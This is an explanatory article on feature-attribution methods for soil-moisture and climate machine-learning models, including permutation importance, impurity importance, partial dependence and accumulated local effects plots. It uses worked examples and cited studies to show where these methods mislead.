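# Explainable AI for soil moisture and climate prediction: how feature attribution works and where it misleads

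## What is being predicted, and what an explanation can tell us

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for working out how a machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its predictions. Environmental scientists apply these methods to models of soil moisture, evaporation, temperature and other land and climate variables. In a typical study, researchers train a model on years of weather and soil records, confirm that it predicts well on records withheld from training, and then publish a ranking or a set of curves showing which inputs mattered. Many also call the top-ranked inputs the "drivers" of soil moisture. This claim is contentious, and whether it is justified depends a good deal on the kind of explanation and the data used to compute it.

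### Soil moisture and where the data come from

Soil moisture is the water in the pores of the soil above the water table. Scientists usually express it as volumetric water content, the volume of water divided by the total volume of the soil, counting grains, water and air together:

$$\theta = \frac{V_{\text{water}}}{V_{\text{soil}}}$$

The unit of soil moisture is cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil (m³/m³). A value of 0.25 means that water takes up a quarter of the soil's volume. Dry sand may hold less than 0.05, and saturated clay around 0.5.

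Soil moisture changes at different speeds depending on depth. The surface layer, roughly the top five centimetres, wets and dries within hours or days. The root zone, the depth from which plants draw water (often taken as the top metre), changes over weeks or months. Farmers mostly need to know about the root zone, because it determines when a crop needs irrigation. Flood forecasters need to know how much more water the soil can hold, since wet ground absorbs less of the next storm and sends more of it to the rivers. Climate scientists study soil moisture because it affects the weather as well as being affected by it. When the ground is moist, the sun's energy goes largely into evaporating water. As the ground dries, more of that energy heats the air, so a drought can make a heatwave worse.

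A model's target is the quantity it learns to predict. Soil-moisture targets come from three kinds of source. One is ground sensors, which are probes in the soil. Most measure how the soil responds to an electric field. Water affects this response far more strongly than minerals or air do, and a calibration curve converts the reading into water content. A probe is accurate for the soil immediately around it, but its reading may not represent moisture in the next field.

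Satellites cover the whole globe but measure moisture less directly. NASA's SMAP satellite, in orbit since 2015, records the microwaves that the ground naturally emits, which weaken as the soil gets wetter. An algorithm corrects for vegetation and temperature to estimate the moisture in the surface layer, averaged over tens of kilometres. This estimate is called a "retrieval".

The third source is reanalysis, a gridded record of past conditions that combines a physical model with observations. ERA5-Land, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives hourly values at several depths back to 1950, on a grid of about nine kilometres. It has no gaps, which makes it convenient for training. But a land model computed these soil moisture values from reconstructed weather, so a machine-learning model trained on them largely learns to imitate that land model.

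Research groups often use more than one of these sources. Sun Yat-sen University's publication list for Wei Shangguan, who works on land-surface data, includes a daily one-kilometre soil-moisture dataset for China based on ground measurements, predictions of SMAP retrievals, and a drought assessment using ERA5-Land. "Soil moisture" means something slightly different in each, so an explanation of a model trained on one target may not apply to another.

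### Inputs and models

An input, or feature, is one variable that a model receives. The usual features are rainfall, air temperature, humidity, solar radiation, satellite measures of vegetation, soil properties such as clay content, and terrain properties such as slope. Many models also receive past soil moisture.

The inputs that help predict soil moisture vary with depth. *Soil Moisture Prediction Using Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Algorithms* (Mankin, 2025) reviewed 144 articles from 2010 to 2024 and found that satellite measures such as vegetation indices and radar backscatter gave critical information about the surface layer. For the root zone, soil properties and surface moisture were generally more reliable predictors than satellite data alone. A ranking of inputs for the top five centimetres is therefore weak evidence about which inputs would help predict moisture in the root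 zone.

Four types of model recur in this literature. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no splits on the inputs (was there less than 2 mm of rain this week?), grown on a random resample of the data. A boosted tree model also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences that carries an internal memory from one time step to the next, so a storm three weeks ago can still affect today's prediction. A convolutional network passes small filters across a gridded map to detect spatial patterns, such as the shape of a weather front.

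In Mankin's count, random forests outperformed the alternatives on this problem in 40 of 67 studies, and neural networks did so in 12 of 27. Those studies end in 2024 and concern estimates from satellite data, so the count doesn't show how the newest neural networks compare.

A person can follow a single decision tree by hand, but not five hundred trees or the weights of an LSTM, so researchers use methods that probe the trained model from outside.

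### Importance, effect and attribution

*Bridging the Gap*, a 2026 review of explainable AI in Earth system science by Huang, Jiang and colleagues in *Science China Earth Sciences*, illustrates the range of explanations with a soil-moisture model and one of its inputs, air temperature. Most of what follows concerns three forms of explanation.

Feature importance is a score for how much the model's accuracy depends on an input, taken over a whole dataset. For air temperature it is a single number, and it gives no indication of whether warmth raises or lowers the prediction. A feature-effect plot supplies that: it is a curve showing how predicted moisture changes as temperature changes. Attribution divides one prediction into signed contributions from its inputs. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for a particular place and day, many attribution methods write it as

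$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_p$$

where $\phi_0$ is the prediction for a baseline, such as the average over the dataset, and each other $\phi_j$ belongs to one of the $p$ inputs. Suppose the baseline is 0.25 m³/m³ and the model predicts 0.18 for a field in August. The attribution might be −0.05 for a month without rain, −0.03 for high temperature and +0.01 for clay soil, which together make up the difference of −0.07.

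Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a local one concerns a single prediction. Importance scores and effect plots are usually global and attributions are local, but researchers often average the sizes of many attributions to get a global ranking. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that adding up absolute values discards the sign of each influence. In a cold region, warmth may melt snow and wet the soil in April, then dry it in July, and a global score would show only that temperature matters.

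A single importance score for a whole record can also hide when an input matters. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025) reports SHAP attributions through a single flow event in a watershed. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate attributions using Shapley values from game theory. At one group of locations, soil moisture contributed little early in the storm, but its contribution rose steeply from about two hours after the rain began. This fits flood forecasters' understanding that the ground fills up and then sheds water.

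Importance and attribution can disagree about the same model without either being wrong. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026) describes a random forest that forecasts soil moisture 24 hours ahead from nineteen inputs. The paper reports both Shapley attributions and permutation importance, which is the rise in a model's error when one input's values are shuffled among the samples. The two methods broadly agreed, with current soil moisture far ahead of the other inputs, but they differed on rain. Among the rainfall inputs, permutation importance ranked the last six hours first, while the Shapley analysis ranked the weekly total first. Permutation importance measures lost accuracy and Shapley attribution measures movement in the predictions, so their rankings need not match. The disagreement also concerned small effects,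 since even the leading input after soil moisture itself, wetness over the past week, scored only 0.0023 m³/m³.

Published work sometimes confuses Shapley values with permutation feature importance. *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026), which deals with soil subsidence, correctly introduces Shapley values as contributions to a model's output. It then states that it estimates them by "permutation feature importance" and describes measuring the increase in error after shuffling, which yields a different quantity. The confusion likely arises because one standard way of estimating Shapley values also involves permutations, but it permutes the order in which inputs enter the calculation and does not shuffle values among samples. A reader of such a paper cannot tell from the label what the bars in a chart measure.

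### How common the practice is

Huang and colleagues reviewed 863 publications on explainable AI in Earth system science, which they found through the Web of Science database. The number published each year has grown exponentially since 2020 and passed 300 in 2024. The papers cover all of Earth science, with soil moisture as one subject among many, and they cluster in fields with plentiful observations, such as water resources and atmospheric science.

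The reviewers examined which explanation methods were used with which models in a subset of 258 open-access articles from leading journals. SHAP, permutation importance, partial dependence plots (PDPs) and LIME were used mostly with tree models. A PDP shows the average prediction when one input is set to the same value in every sample, and LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction. For LSTMs and convolutional networks, researchers more often used techniques based on the network's gradients or internal states. The subset favours well-cited papers, so it reflects prominent practice better than average practice.

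The share of machine-learning studies that include an explanation is less clear. Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience*, called uptake "currently limited". Huang and colleagues cite the same paper for a share above 20%. Both descriptions could be fair, since most studies would still lack an explanation if about a fifth included one.

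### Three questions that one chart cannot settle

Readers use an importance chart to try to answer at least three questions: what this model computes, which inputs any good model needs, and what makes soil wetter or drier in the world. The methods in this field mostly address the first question, and the other two need further evidence.

An explanation applies only to the model that researchers ran it on. The irrigation system above includes a second random forest, which corrects the errors of a physical model. The developers explained only the forest that predicts moisture directly, and argued that it represents the predictive part of the system because the two forests share the same inputs and settings. Those similarities don't seem enough, because the forests have different targets and so compute different functions. A forest that predicts tomorrow's moisture will rely on today's moisture,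 but one that predicts the physical model's errors may not, because the physical model has already taken today's moisture into account.

A feature ranking from one model doesn't show which inputs every good model needs. Suppose two teams train models on the same station's records, which include air and soil temperature. One team's random forest splits mainly on air temperature, the other's boosted trees rely on soil temperature, and the two models have the same error. Each team's ranking is correct for its own model, yet neither input is indispensable. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for the many models that predict about equally well while using their inputs differently. To claim that soil-moisture prediction requires an input, a researcher has to compare models across that set, or at least retrain without the input and see whether accuracy falls.

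Identifying what drives soil moisture in the real world is even harder. In the example, sunshine warms the air and the ground and also evaporates water, so temperature may rank highly as a stand-in for sunshine. Dry soil also heats the air above it, so part of the association runs from moisture to temperature. The dominant input in the irrigation model was soil moisture itself, which is useful for a forecast because soil holds water from one day to the next, but does not explain why the field was wet.

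Higgs and colleagues showed that accurate prediction does not guarantee a physically correct explanation. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos, and derived the physically correct explanations from the equations. The network was nearly perfect on test data, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999, yet its explanations could differ most from the correct ones where its forecasts were best. Lorenz-63 is much simpler than a real landscape. But the complete inputs and lack of measurement noise made this an easy case, and I would not expect accuracy to be a better guarantee with dozens of correlated weather variables.

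Explanations can still be useful for science. In *How Interpretable Machine Learning Can Benefit Process Understanding in the Geosciences*, Jiang, Sweet and colleagues (2024) recommend using them to quantify relationships in a specific context, generate hypotheses about mechanisms and evaluate process-based models. Researchers can reasonably draw a hypothesis from an importance chart, provided that somebody then tests it by other means.

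### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what scientists expect from physics. It can easily be one without the other, because an explanation method can describe a model incorrectly, and a model can predict well using relationships that make no physical sense.

Suppose a faithful explanation shows that a model predicts wetter soil after a week without rain. The explanation is implausible but very useful, because it exposes a fault in the model, the data or, occasionally, the scientist's expectations. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful does more harm, because it looks right and nobody investigates further. Higgs and colleagues warn that agreement with a scientist's prior understanding does not prove that an explanation reflects the model, and that experts may reasonably disagree about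 what is physically sensible.

In practice, researchers rely heavily on plausibility to judge explanations. Huang and colleagues observe that prior knowledge commonly serves as the "ground truth", and their own example shows why this is a problem. In a 2023 soil-moisture study, several explanation methods together identified soil temperature as the dominant control, which their review describes as consistent with thermodynamic principles. Warm soil does lose water faster. But dry soil also warms faster than wet soil, because it has less water to heat and less to evaporate, so the same principles are also consistent with soil moisture influencing temperature.

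## Ranking inputs by shuffling them

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when a researcher shuffles the values of one input. It requires only the model's predictions, so it works for both a random forest and an LSTM. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) extended it to any prediction model.

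### The procedure

For a soil-moisture model that has rain among its inputs, the steps are:

1. Train the model, and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Measure its error on test records withheld from training.
3. Shuffle the rain column, so that each record gets the rainfall of some other record but keeps its own temperature, clay content and measured soil moisture.
4. Run the model on the altered records and measure the error again.
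5. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the resulting errors.
6. Put the rain back and do the same for the next input.

The shuffled column holds the same rainfall values, with the same average and spread, but they are no longer connected to the soil moisture in each record. If the model doesn't use rainfall, its error doesn't change.

Fisher and colleagues call the resulting quantity model reliance. Let $X_1$ be the input in question, $X_2$ all the other inputs, $Y$ the measured target and $L$ the loss, such as the squared error. With $a$ and $b$ standing for two records drawn independently,

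$$e_{\text{orig}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(X_1^{b}, X_2^{b}),\,Y^{b}\big), \qquad e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(X_1^{a}, X_2^{b}),\,Y^{b}\big)$$

and model reliance is the ratio of the two errors, or alternatively their difference:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}, \qquad MR_{\text{difference}}(f) = e_{\text{switch}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f)$$

Suppose a model's mean squared error is 0.0016, and shuffling rain raises it to 0.0040. The ratio is 0.0040 / 0.0016 = 2.5, and the difference is 0.0024. A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on rain. A ratio below 1 means shuffled rain gave better predictions than real rain, which can happen by chance or because the model learned a relationship with the wrong sign.

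Within one model, the ratio and the difference always rank the inputs in the same order, because both compare every input with the same original error. The ratio is less reliable for comparing models, because it also depends on each model's original error. If a better model starts from an error of 0.0004 and shuffling rain adds the same 0.0024, its ratio is 7.

The scores of separate inputs also don't add up to a total. Rain may wet clay soil and sandy soil differently, and a model that has learned this needs both rain and clay as inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS at LMU Munich, explains that shuffling an input destroys its interactions along with its own effect. The joint effect of rain and clay therefore counts towards both scores.

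### The score built into random forests

Many published importance charts instead show impurity importance, which random-forest software calculates during training. Each split in a tree divides a group of records in two, and the training algorithm picks the split that makes the two new groups as uniform as possible. For soil moisture, "impurity" usually means the variance of the target within a group. If a group has a variance of 0.010 and a split on rain leaves two groups whose weighted average variance is 0.006, the split reduces the variance by 0.004. This reduction is then multiplied by the group's share of all the records. The impurity importance of rain is the sum of these scaled reductions over all its splits in a tree, averaged across the trees.

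This score tallies how useful each input looked during training. Huang and colleagues list it among the methods that perturb a model's inputs, but it doesn't change them. Because it relies on training, it can be biased towards inputs with many distinct values. In a sample of 120 records, an input with two values allows one split, while a continuous input allows up to 119. Some of those 119 will separate wet records from dry ones by chance, and the algorithm picks the one that appears to separate them best.

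Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested importance scores on simulated data in which no input had any connection to the target. One input was continuous and the others had between two and twenty categories. Across 1,000 simulations, the impurity score was strongly biased towards the continuous input and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for every input, as it should. But it varied most between runs for the input with twenty categories, so a single run could still rank an irrelevant input near the top.

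Environmental datasets often have this mixture of inputs. In daily records from twenty stations, clay content takes at most twenty values while air temperature takes thousands, so the impurity score favours temperature. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) developed a corrected score that removes this bias and takes little longer to compute, so speed is a poor reason to use the original.

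The impurity score is still in use. *A Unified Multisensor Machine-Learning Framework for Live Fuel Moisture Content Retrieval* (2026) estimates the water content of living vegetation, which affects how readily it burns, and adds up impurity importances for each group of inputs. Weather accounts for 0.428 of the total in the grassland model. The paper treats the numbers as diagnostic and sensibly warns that a low score for satellite vegetation indices in shrubland does not mean those indices carry little information, but a reader who looks only at the chart will miss this warning.

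### Choices that change the ranking

Permutation importance measured on training records includes an input's contribution to memorising noise. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example from the Python library scikit-learn, adds two columns of random values to the Titanic passenger list and trains a forest to predict who survived. The forest classifies every training passenger correctly, but only 81.4% of the test passengers. The impurity score ranks the random numerical column among the most important inputs. Both random columns also have noticeable permutation importance on the training records, but close to zero on the test records.

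Fisher and colleagues proved that the same records can be used to train a model and to measure the importance of its inputs if the sample is large enough and the class of candidate models is simple enough. Those conditions would be hard to establish for a deep network trained on a few years of weather, so test records are the better default.

**The error measure.** Taking the square root of the mean squared error shrinks the gaps between scores. In the worked example, the root-mean-square error rises from 0.040 to 0.063 m³/m³, a ratio of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the squared errors. This doesn't change the order of the inputs, but switching to the mean absolute error can. Suppose an otherwise perfect model has an error of 0.10 on ten days out of a hundred when rain is shuffled, and an error of 0.02 every day when temperature is shuffled. Rain then ranks first by mean squared error (0.0010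 against 0.0004), but temperature ranks first by mean absolute error (0.020 against 0.010). A flood forecaster, who cares about a few large misses, has reason to prefer squared error.

**The number of repeats.** A single shuffle may by chance give many records a rainfall close to their own. Averaging over several shuffles reduces this effect, and scikit-learn's demonstration uses ten. Fisher and colleagues eliminate it by pairing each record with the rainfall from every other record, which takes almost 14 million predictions per input for 3,700 test records. They also offer an alternative that needs far fewer predictions, in which values are swapped between two halves of the sample. Error bars from repeated shuffles are easy to over-interpret because they measure only the variation due to shuffling. They don't show whether a second model, trained on the same data with a different random seed,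 would rank the inputs differently.

Software often stores a category, such as land cover, as several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. If a researcher shuffles these columns separately, a field can end up with two land-cover types or none. *Predicting Mycotoxin Contamination in Irish Oats Using Deep and Transfer Learning* (2025), which predicts fungal toxins in oats, avoids this by shuffling all the columns of a category together. The histories of humidity, rainfall and temperature ranked highest, ahead of crop rotation and variety.

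Shuffling inputs as a group also helps when they carry much the same information, because a model that loses only one can still use the others. Correlation distorts single-input scores in other ways too, as *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) showed. A group can be as large as a whole part of the climate system, such as the atmosphere or the land. *Skillful Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting of Extreme Events with a Multi-Sphere Coupled Probabilistic Model* (2025) shuffles the initial conditions of a model that forecasts weather several weeks ahead, and compares the contributions of variables from different parts of the system. Soil variables mattered for the model's forecasts of extreme heat. The paper infers that skilful forecasts of such heat require land–atmosphere interactions, but shuffling one model's inputs supports only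 the narrower claim that this model's skill depends on soil variables.

An LSTM may receive thirty days of rain as a single input. Wikle, Datta and colleagues (2022) note in *An illustration of model agnostic explainability methods applied to environmental data* that shuffling can be difficult with time-dependent inputs. Swapping entire thirty-day series between records keeps each storm intact, but shuffling each day separately produces unrealistic rain sequences, and the error then partly reflects how the model responds to them.

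If a researcher shuffles whole daily maps between dates, clay content scores exactly zero, however much the model uses it, because its map is the same every day. Clay can get a nonzero score only if its values are shuffled between places. For rain, shuffling values between dates tests whether the model uses when it rained, and shuffling them between places tests whether it uses where it rained.

### A ranking led by rain and a ranking led by past moisture

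*Interpreting Conv-LSTM for Spatio-Temporal Soil Moisture Prediction in China* (*Agriculture*, 2023) applied permutation importance to a network that predicts soil moisture across China. A Conv-LSTM is an LSTM with convolutional filters, so it keeps a memory for each cell of a map and also uses information from neighbouring cells. The data were daily ERA5-Land fields for 2016 to 2018, resampled to a 36-kilometre grid, and the target was moisture in the top seven centimetres of soil. The network received six weather inputs (rain, air temperature, solar radiation, thermal radiation and two wind components) and six fixed inputs (sand, silt, clay, bulk density, land cover and elevation).

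Over the test period, from December 2017 to December 2018, the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 and a root-mean-square error of 0.040 m³/m³. Rain ranked first, with a median importance above 20%. Bulk density, clay and silt came next, followed by thermal radiation and air temperature, and wind came last. The paper concludes that rainfall patterns and soil characteristics largely govern soil moisture in China.

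The study also strengthened the case for the soil inputs by training a second network without any of the six fixed inputs. Its error was 0.055 m³/m³, which makes its squared error nearly double that of the first network. Fisher and colleagues distinguish this retraining test from model reliance because it measures whether the other inputs can make up for the missing ones, and here they could not. The test removed all six inputs together, so it doesn't confirm that bulk density matters more than elevation.

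There are two reasons to discount the rest of the ranking somewhat. The study averaged its importance scores over the training period, so they may partly reflect noise the model memorised. The target also came from ERA5-Land, so a high rank for rain may reflect how that dataset's land model works more than how China's soils behave.

*An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* uses ground sensors to predict soil moisture at a depth of 30 centimetres a day ahead. The data are three years of hourly readings from one station on rainfed cropland in Calabria, southern Italy. The permutation scores come from the test records, which are later than the training records. Current moisture ranked first by a clear margin, followed by readings from the previous hours, with rain and temperature lower still. The test period runs from mid-December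 to the end of May, so the ranking does not cover a Mediterranean summer.

The two results are compatible, even though rain ranks first in one list and low in the other. The Chinese network did not receive past soil moisture as an input, so it had to estimate the state of the soil from the weather, and rain is the obvious predictor. In the Italian forest, nine of the nineteen inputs were derived from soil-moisture readings. The depths also differ, and rain reaches the top seven centimetres sooner and more reliably than it reaches a probe at thirty centimetres.

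### Why past soil moisture usually comes first

Soil stores water. Over one day, the moisture of a layer of depth $Z$ changes according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{P - E - D}{Z}$$

where $P$ is the rain that soaks in, $E$ is evaporation and uptake by plants, and $D$ is drainage and runoff. For a layer 300 mm deep, even 15 mm of absorbed rain raises $\theta$ by only 0.05. On most days the change is far smaller, so today's value is already a good forecast of tomorrow's. It also sums up the weather of the preceding weeks, which leaves less for the rainfall inputs to add.

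At the Italian station, persistence, which forecasts no change from today, had an $R^2$ of 0.934. The tuned random forest reached 0.945, and its root-mean-square error was 8.4% lower than that of persistence. Most of the untuned models in the study, including an LSTM, did worse than persistence.

These figures give a rough estimate of how high past soil moisture would score in a model that has learned nothing about weather. The persistence forecast has a mean squared error of $(1 - 0.934)\sigma^2 = 0.066\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of soil moisture. Shuffling replaces the latest reading with one from an unrelated day, which raises the expected squared error to $2\sigma^2$. Model reliance, the ratio of the two errors, is then 2 / 0.066, or about 30. Past soil moisture should therefore rank first even in a model that only copies its latest reading.

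Past soil moisture also dominates when other attribution methods are used. *Deep learning for flash drought forecasting and interpretation* (2025) applied a gradient-based method to forecasts of fast-developing droughts in the United States. During drought onset, past soil moisture contributed about ten times as much as the climate inputs. Its influence lasted about 16 days on average, and longer in the Northeast and Midwest than in the Southeast.

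Rain still matters to soil moisture, but a ranking covers only the inputs that the model had, and the rain that matters most for tomorrow's moisture has often not fallen yet. When the developer of the Italian system supplied its full version with the rain that actually fell over the next 24 hours, its improvement over persistence rose from 9.4% to 33.4%. Training a model on the daily change instead of the level is a better way to learn which inputs change soil moisture. The model then gains nothing by copying today's value, and past moisture scores highly only if wet soil and dry soil change at different rates.

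### Direction and shape

A simple case shows why importance scores have no sign. Suppose soil moisture equals a constant plus $b$ times an input $X$ plus random noise, and a model has learned this relationship exactly. With squared error, shuffling $X$ raises the error by

$$e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}} = 2b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

The slope $b$ is squared, so the score doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the predicted soil moisture. In the worked example, where the difference was 0.0024, a rise of one standard deviation in $X$ would raise or lower the prediction by about 0.035 m³/m³. The formula also contains the variance of $X$, so importance depends on the dataset as well as the model. Clay content will score low in a region where it varies little, even if the model responds to it strongly.

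In the Chinese study, air temperature ranked in the middle, but that rank hid opposite effects in different regions. A separate gradient analysis in the same paper found that warmth lowered predicted moisture across most of the country but raised it in some western regions, and that the effect was larger where it was cold.

Permutation importance also doesn't show the shape of the relationship between an input and the target. An input might matter steadily across its range, only beyond a threshold, or most at its two extremes. *Assessing global drivers of forest transpiration using clustered machine learning models* (2026) looks for such cases by comparing permutation importance with the Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. If an accurate model depends heavily on an input that has almost no Spearman correlation with the target, the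 relationship probably changes direction somewhere, as it would if trees transpired most at moderate temperatures. The comparison takes little computation and is worth making, but it can't identify the shape. A near-zero correlation could equally come from an input that raises transpiration in wet forests and lowers it in dry ones.

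## Plotting how predictions change with one input

An importance score doesn't show whether predictions rise or fall as an input changes, or the shape of that relationship. To see these, researchers mostly use three kinds of feature-effect plot: the partial dependence plot (PDP), the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve and the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. All three need only the model's predictions. PDPs and ALE plots have the same shape when the inputs are independent, but weather inputs rarely are, and the two plots can then differ greatly.

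### Partial dependence and individual curves

Jerome Friedman introduced PDPs in 2001. To draw one for soil temperature, a researcher takes a trained soil-moisture model and follows these steps:

1. Choose a series of temperatures, say every two degrees from −10 °C to 16 °C.
2. Set soil temperature to the first of these in every record, and leave the other inputs as they were.
3. Run the model on the altered records and average the predictions.
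4. Do the same for the other temperatures and join up the averages.

With $x_{i,\setminus j}$ standing for all the inputs of record $i$ except input $j$, the PDP of input $j$ over $n$ records is

$$\hat f_{\text{PDP}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,\, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

An ICE curve uses the same predictions without the averaging. Each record gets its own curve, $f(x, x_{i,\setminus j})$, which shows how the prediction for that place and day would change if only the one input changed. The PDP is the average of all the ICE curves. Since the curves start at different heights, researchers often centre them by subtracting each curve's value at a common reference point $x_0$:

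$$\hat f_{\text{ICE},i}(x) - \hat f_{\text{ICE},i}(x_0) = f(x,\, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(x_0,\, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

If the centred curves lie on top of each other, the input has the same effect everywhere. If they fan out or cross, its effect depends on the other inputs, and the average curve may describe few of the records. Wadoux and Molnar (2022), in *Beyond prediction*, found this in a random forest that maps organic carbon in French topsoil. In the Maine-et-Loire region, the average curve for elevation was almost flat, but at some locations the predicted carbon fell sharply, by more than 8 g/kg, between sea level and the region's mean elevation of 68 metres.

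### Combinations that never occur

Setting one input to the same value in every record can produce impossible weather, such as warm soil in midwinter. *ExplainAI*, a tutorial by Huang, Shuangguan and Zhang for a software package of explanation methods, uses three years of daily records from a station at Haibei in China. The inputs include soil temperature and the day of the year. In the first 40 days of every year, the soil stayed below about −5 °C, and from day 325 onwards it never rose above about 0.4 °C.

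The PDP of soil temperature includes combinations outside these limits. Its value at 16 °C is an average over all 1,096 days, including 120 days in January and early February that are given a summer soil temperature but keep their winter radiation. Its value at −10 °C includes July days with frozen soil and midsummer radiation. The model was not trained on such days, so its predictions for them depend on how that type of model extrapolates. ICE curves have the same problem, but a reader can ignore the parts of each curve far from the record's real value.

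Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed how badly this can distort a PDP. He simulated 200 records with two nearly equal inputs and computed the target exactly as $x_1 + x_2^2$. He then fitted a decision tree with 100 final groups. A tree divides the space of inputs into rectangles and gives one prediction for each, so some rectangles stretched from the observed records into the empty corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high. The tree's predictions there were far too high, and because the PDP included them in its average, it was much too high at low values of $x_1$.

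Apley also fitted neural networks to 50 simulated datasets of the same kind, with some noise added to the target. The networks were about as accurate as the noise allowed, yet many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. An accuracy test cannot detect this problem because the test records, like the training records, don't contain the impossible combinations.

The same concern applies when researchers use a PDP to measure a physical relationship. In *Using Machine Learning with Partial Dependence Analysis*, Trok, Davenport and colleagues applied partial dependence to a convolutional network to study how strongly soil moisture is coupled to air temperature. If a network also receives weather data, a PDP of soil moisture includes the network's predictions for very dry soil in weather that normally keeps soil wet.

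Correlated inputs don't always distort a PDP. Apley found that the PDPs and ALE plots were nearly identical for a model of income trained on US census data from 30,162 people. But a researcher can't know whether the two plots will agree before drawing both.

### Accumulated local effects

What Apley calls a marginal plot averages the predictions only for records whose soil temperature is already close to the value of interest. This avoids days with impossible combinations of inputs, but warm days also tend to be sunny, so the temperature curve includes the effect of sunshine.

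ALE plots, which Apley proposed in the same paper, also use nearby records but average differences between predictions:

1. Divide the observed range of the input into intervals, usually with equal numbers of records.
2. For each record in an interval, predict twice: once with the input at the interval's lower edge and once with it at the upper edge. The other inputs keep their real values.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences over the interval.
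4. Add up the averages, starting from the lowest interval.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the records is zero.

Suppose soil temperature was between 10 and 12 °C on four days, and the differences in predicted moisture were −0.003, −0.005, −0.004 and −0.004 m³/m³, an average of −0.004. If the average for the next interval, 12 to 14 °C, is −0.006, the curve falls by 0.010 m³/m³ between 10 and 14 °C.

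Let the intervals have edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$, let $N(k)$ be the interval from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, and let $n(k)$ be the number of records in it. If $x$ falls in interval $k(x)$, the curve before centring is

$$\tilde f_{\text{ALE}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n(k)} \sum_{i:\,x_{i,j}\in N(k)} \big[f(z_k,\, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1},\, x_{i,\setminus j})\big]$$

A January day at Haibei with soil at −8 °C now contributes predictions only for slightly colder or warmer soil. The subtraction also removes the separate effects of other inputs. In Apley's simulation, where the target was $x_1 + x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same in both predictions and cancels, leaving only the change in $x_1$. The ALE curves were close to the true effects for the tree and for all 50 neural networks.

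ALE plots are also faster to compute. Each one takes $2n$ predictions, regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP takes $n$ predictions for every point on its grid. On the census data, an ALE plot took about nine seconds and a PDP with 100 grid points took about nine minutes.

Researchers can also draw an ALE plot for two inputs together, over a grid of rectangles. For each record in a rectangle, they measure how much the effect of the first input changes between the lower and upper edges of the second. They add up these changes and then subtract the two inputs' separate effects. The resulting surface is easy to misread because it shows only the interaction. In the census model, when a 75-year-old's working week rose from 35 to 80 hours, the interaction between age and working hours fell by 0.5. The total effect was still a rise of about 0.6, because the separate effect of working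 hours was larger.

### When the two curves disagree

In a simple example from Apley's paper, two inputs are standardized, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the model multiplies them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

For the PDP of $x_1$, the researcher fixes $x_1$ and averages over every value of $x_2$ in the dataset. Those values average zero, so

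$$f_{\text{PDP}}(x_1) = x_1\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$$

and the PDP is flat.

For the ALE curve, the local effect of $x_1$ is the slope of the prediction as $x_1$ changes, which is $x_2$. Among records where $x_1$ equals some value $z$, the average of $x_2$ is $0.9z$. Adding up these slopes from 0 to $x_1$ gives

$$\int_{0}^{x_1} 0.9\,z\,dz = 0.45\,x_1^2$$

The average of $x_1^2$ is 1, so centring subtracts 0.45:

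$$f_{\text{ALE}}(x_1) = 0.45\,(x_1^2 - 1)$$

Apley's 2016 text prints this result as $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That is twice what his own definition gives.

| Value of $x_1$ | PDP | Centred ALE | Average prediction for records with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.35 | 3.6 |

Both curves are correct. The PDP shows the average prediction if every record had the same value of $x_1$ but kept its own $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ raises the prediction where $x_2$ is positive and lowers it where $x_2$ is negative, and these effects cancel in the average. The ALE curve describes the effect of small changes in $x_1$ on records whose actual $x_1$ is close to the value being plotted. When $x_1$ is around 2, $x_2$ is usually around 1.8, so a small rise in $x_1$ raises the prediction. When $x_1$ is around −2,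 the same rise lowers it, so the curve is U-shaped.

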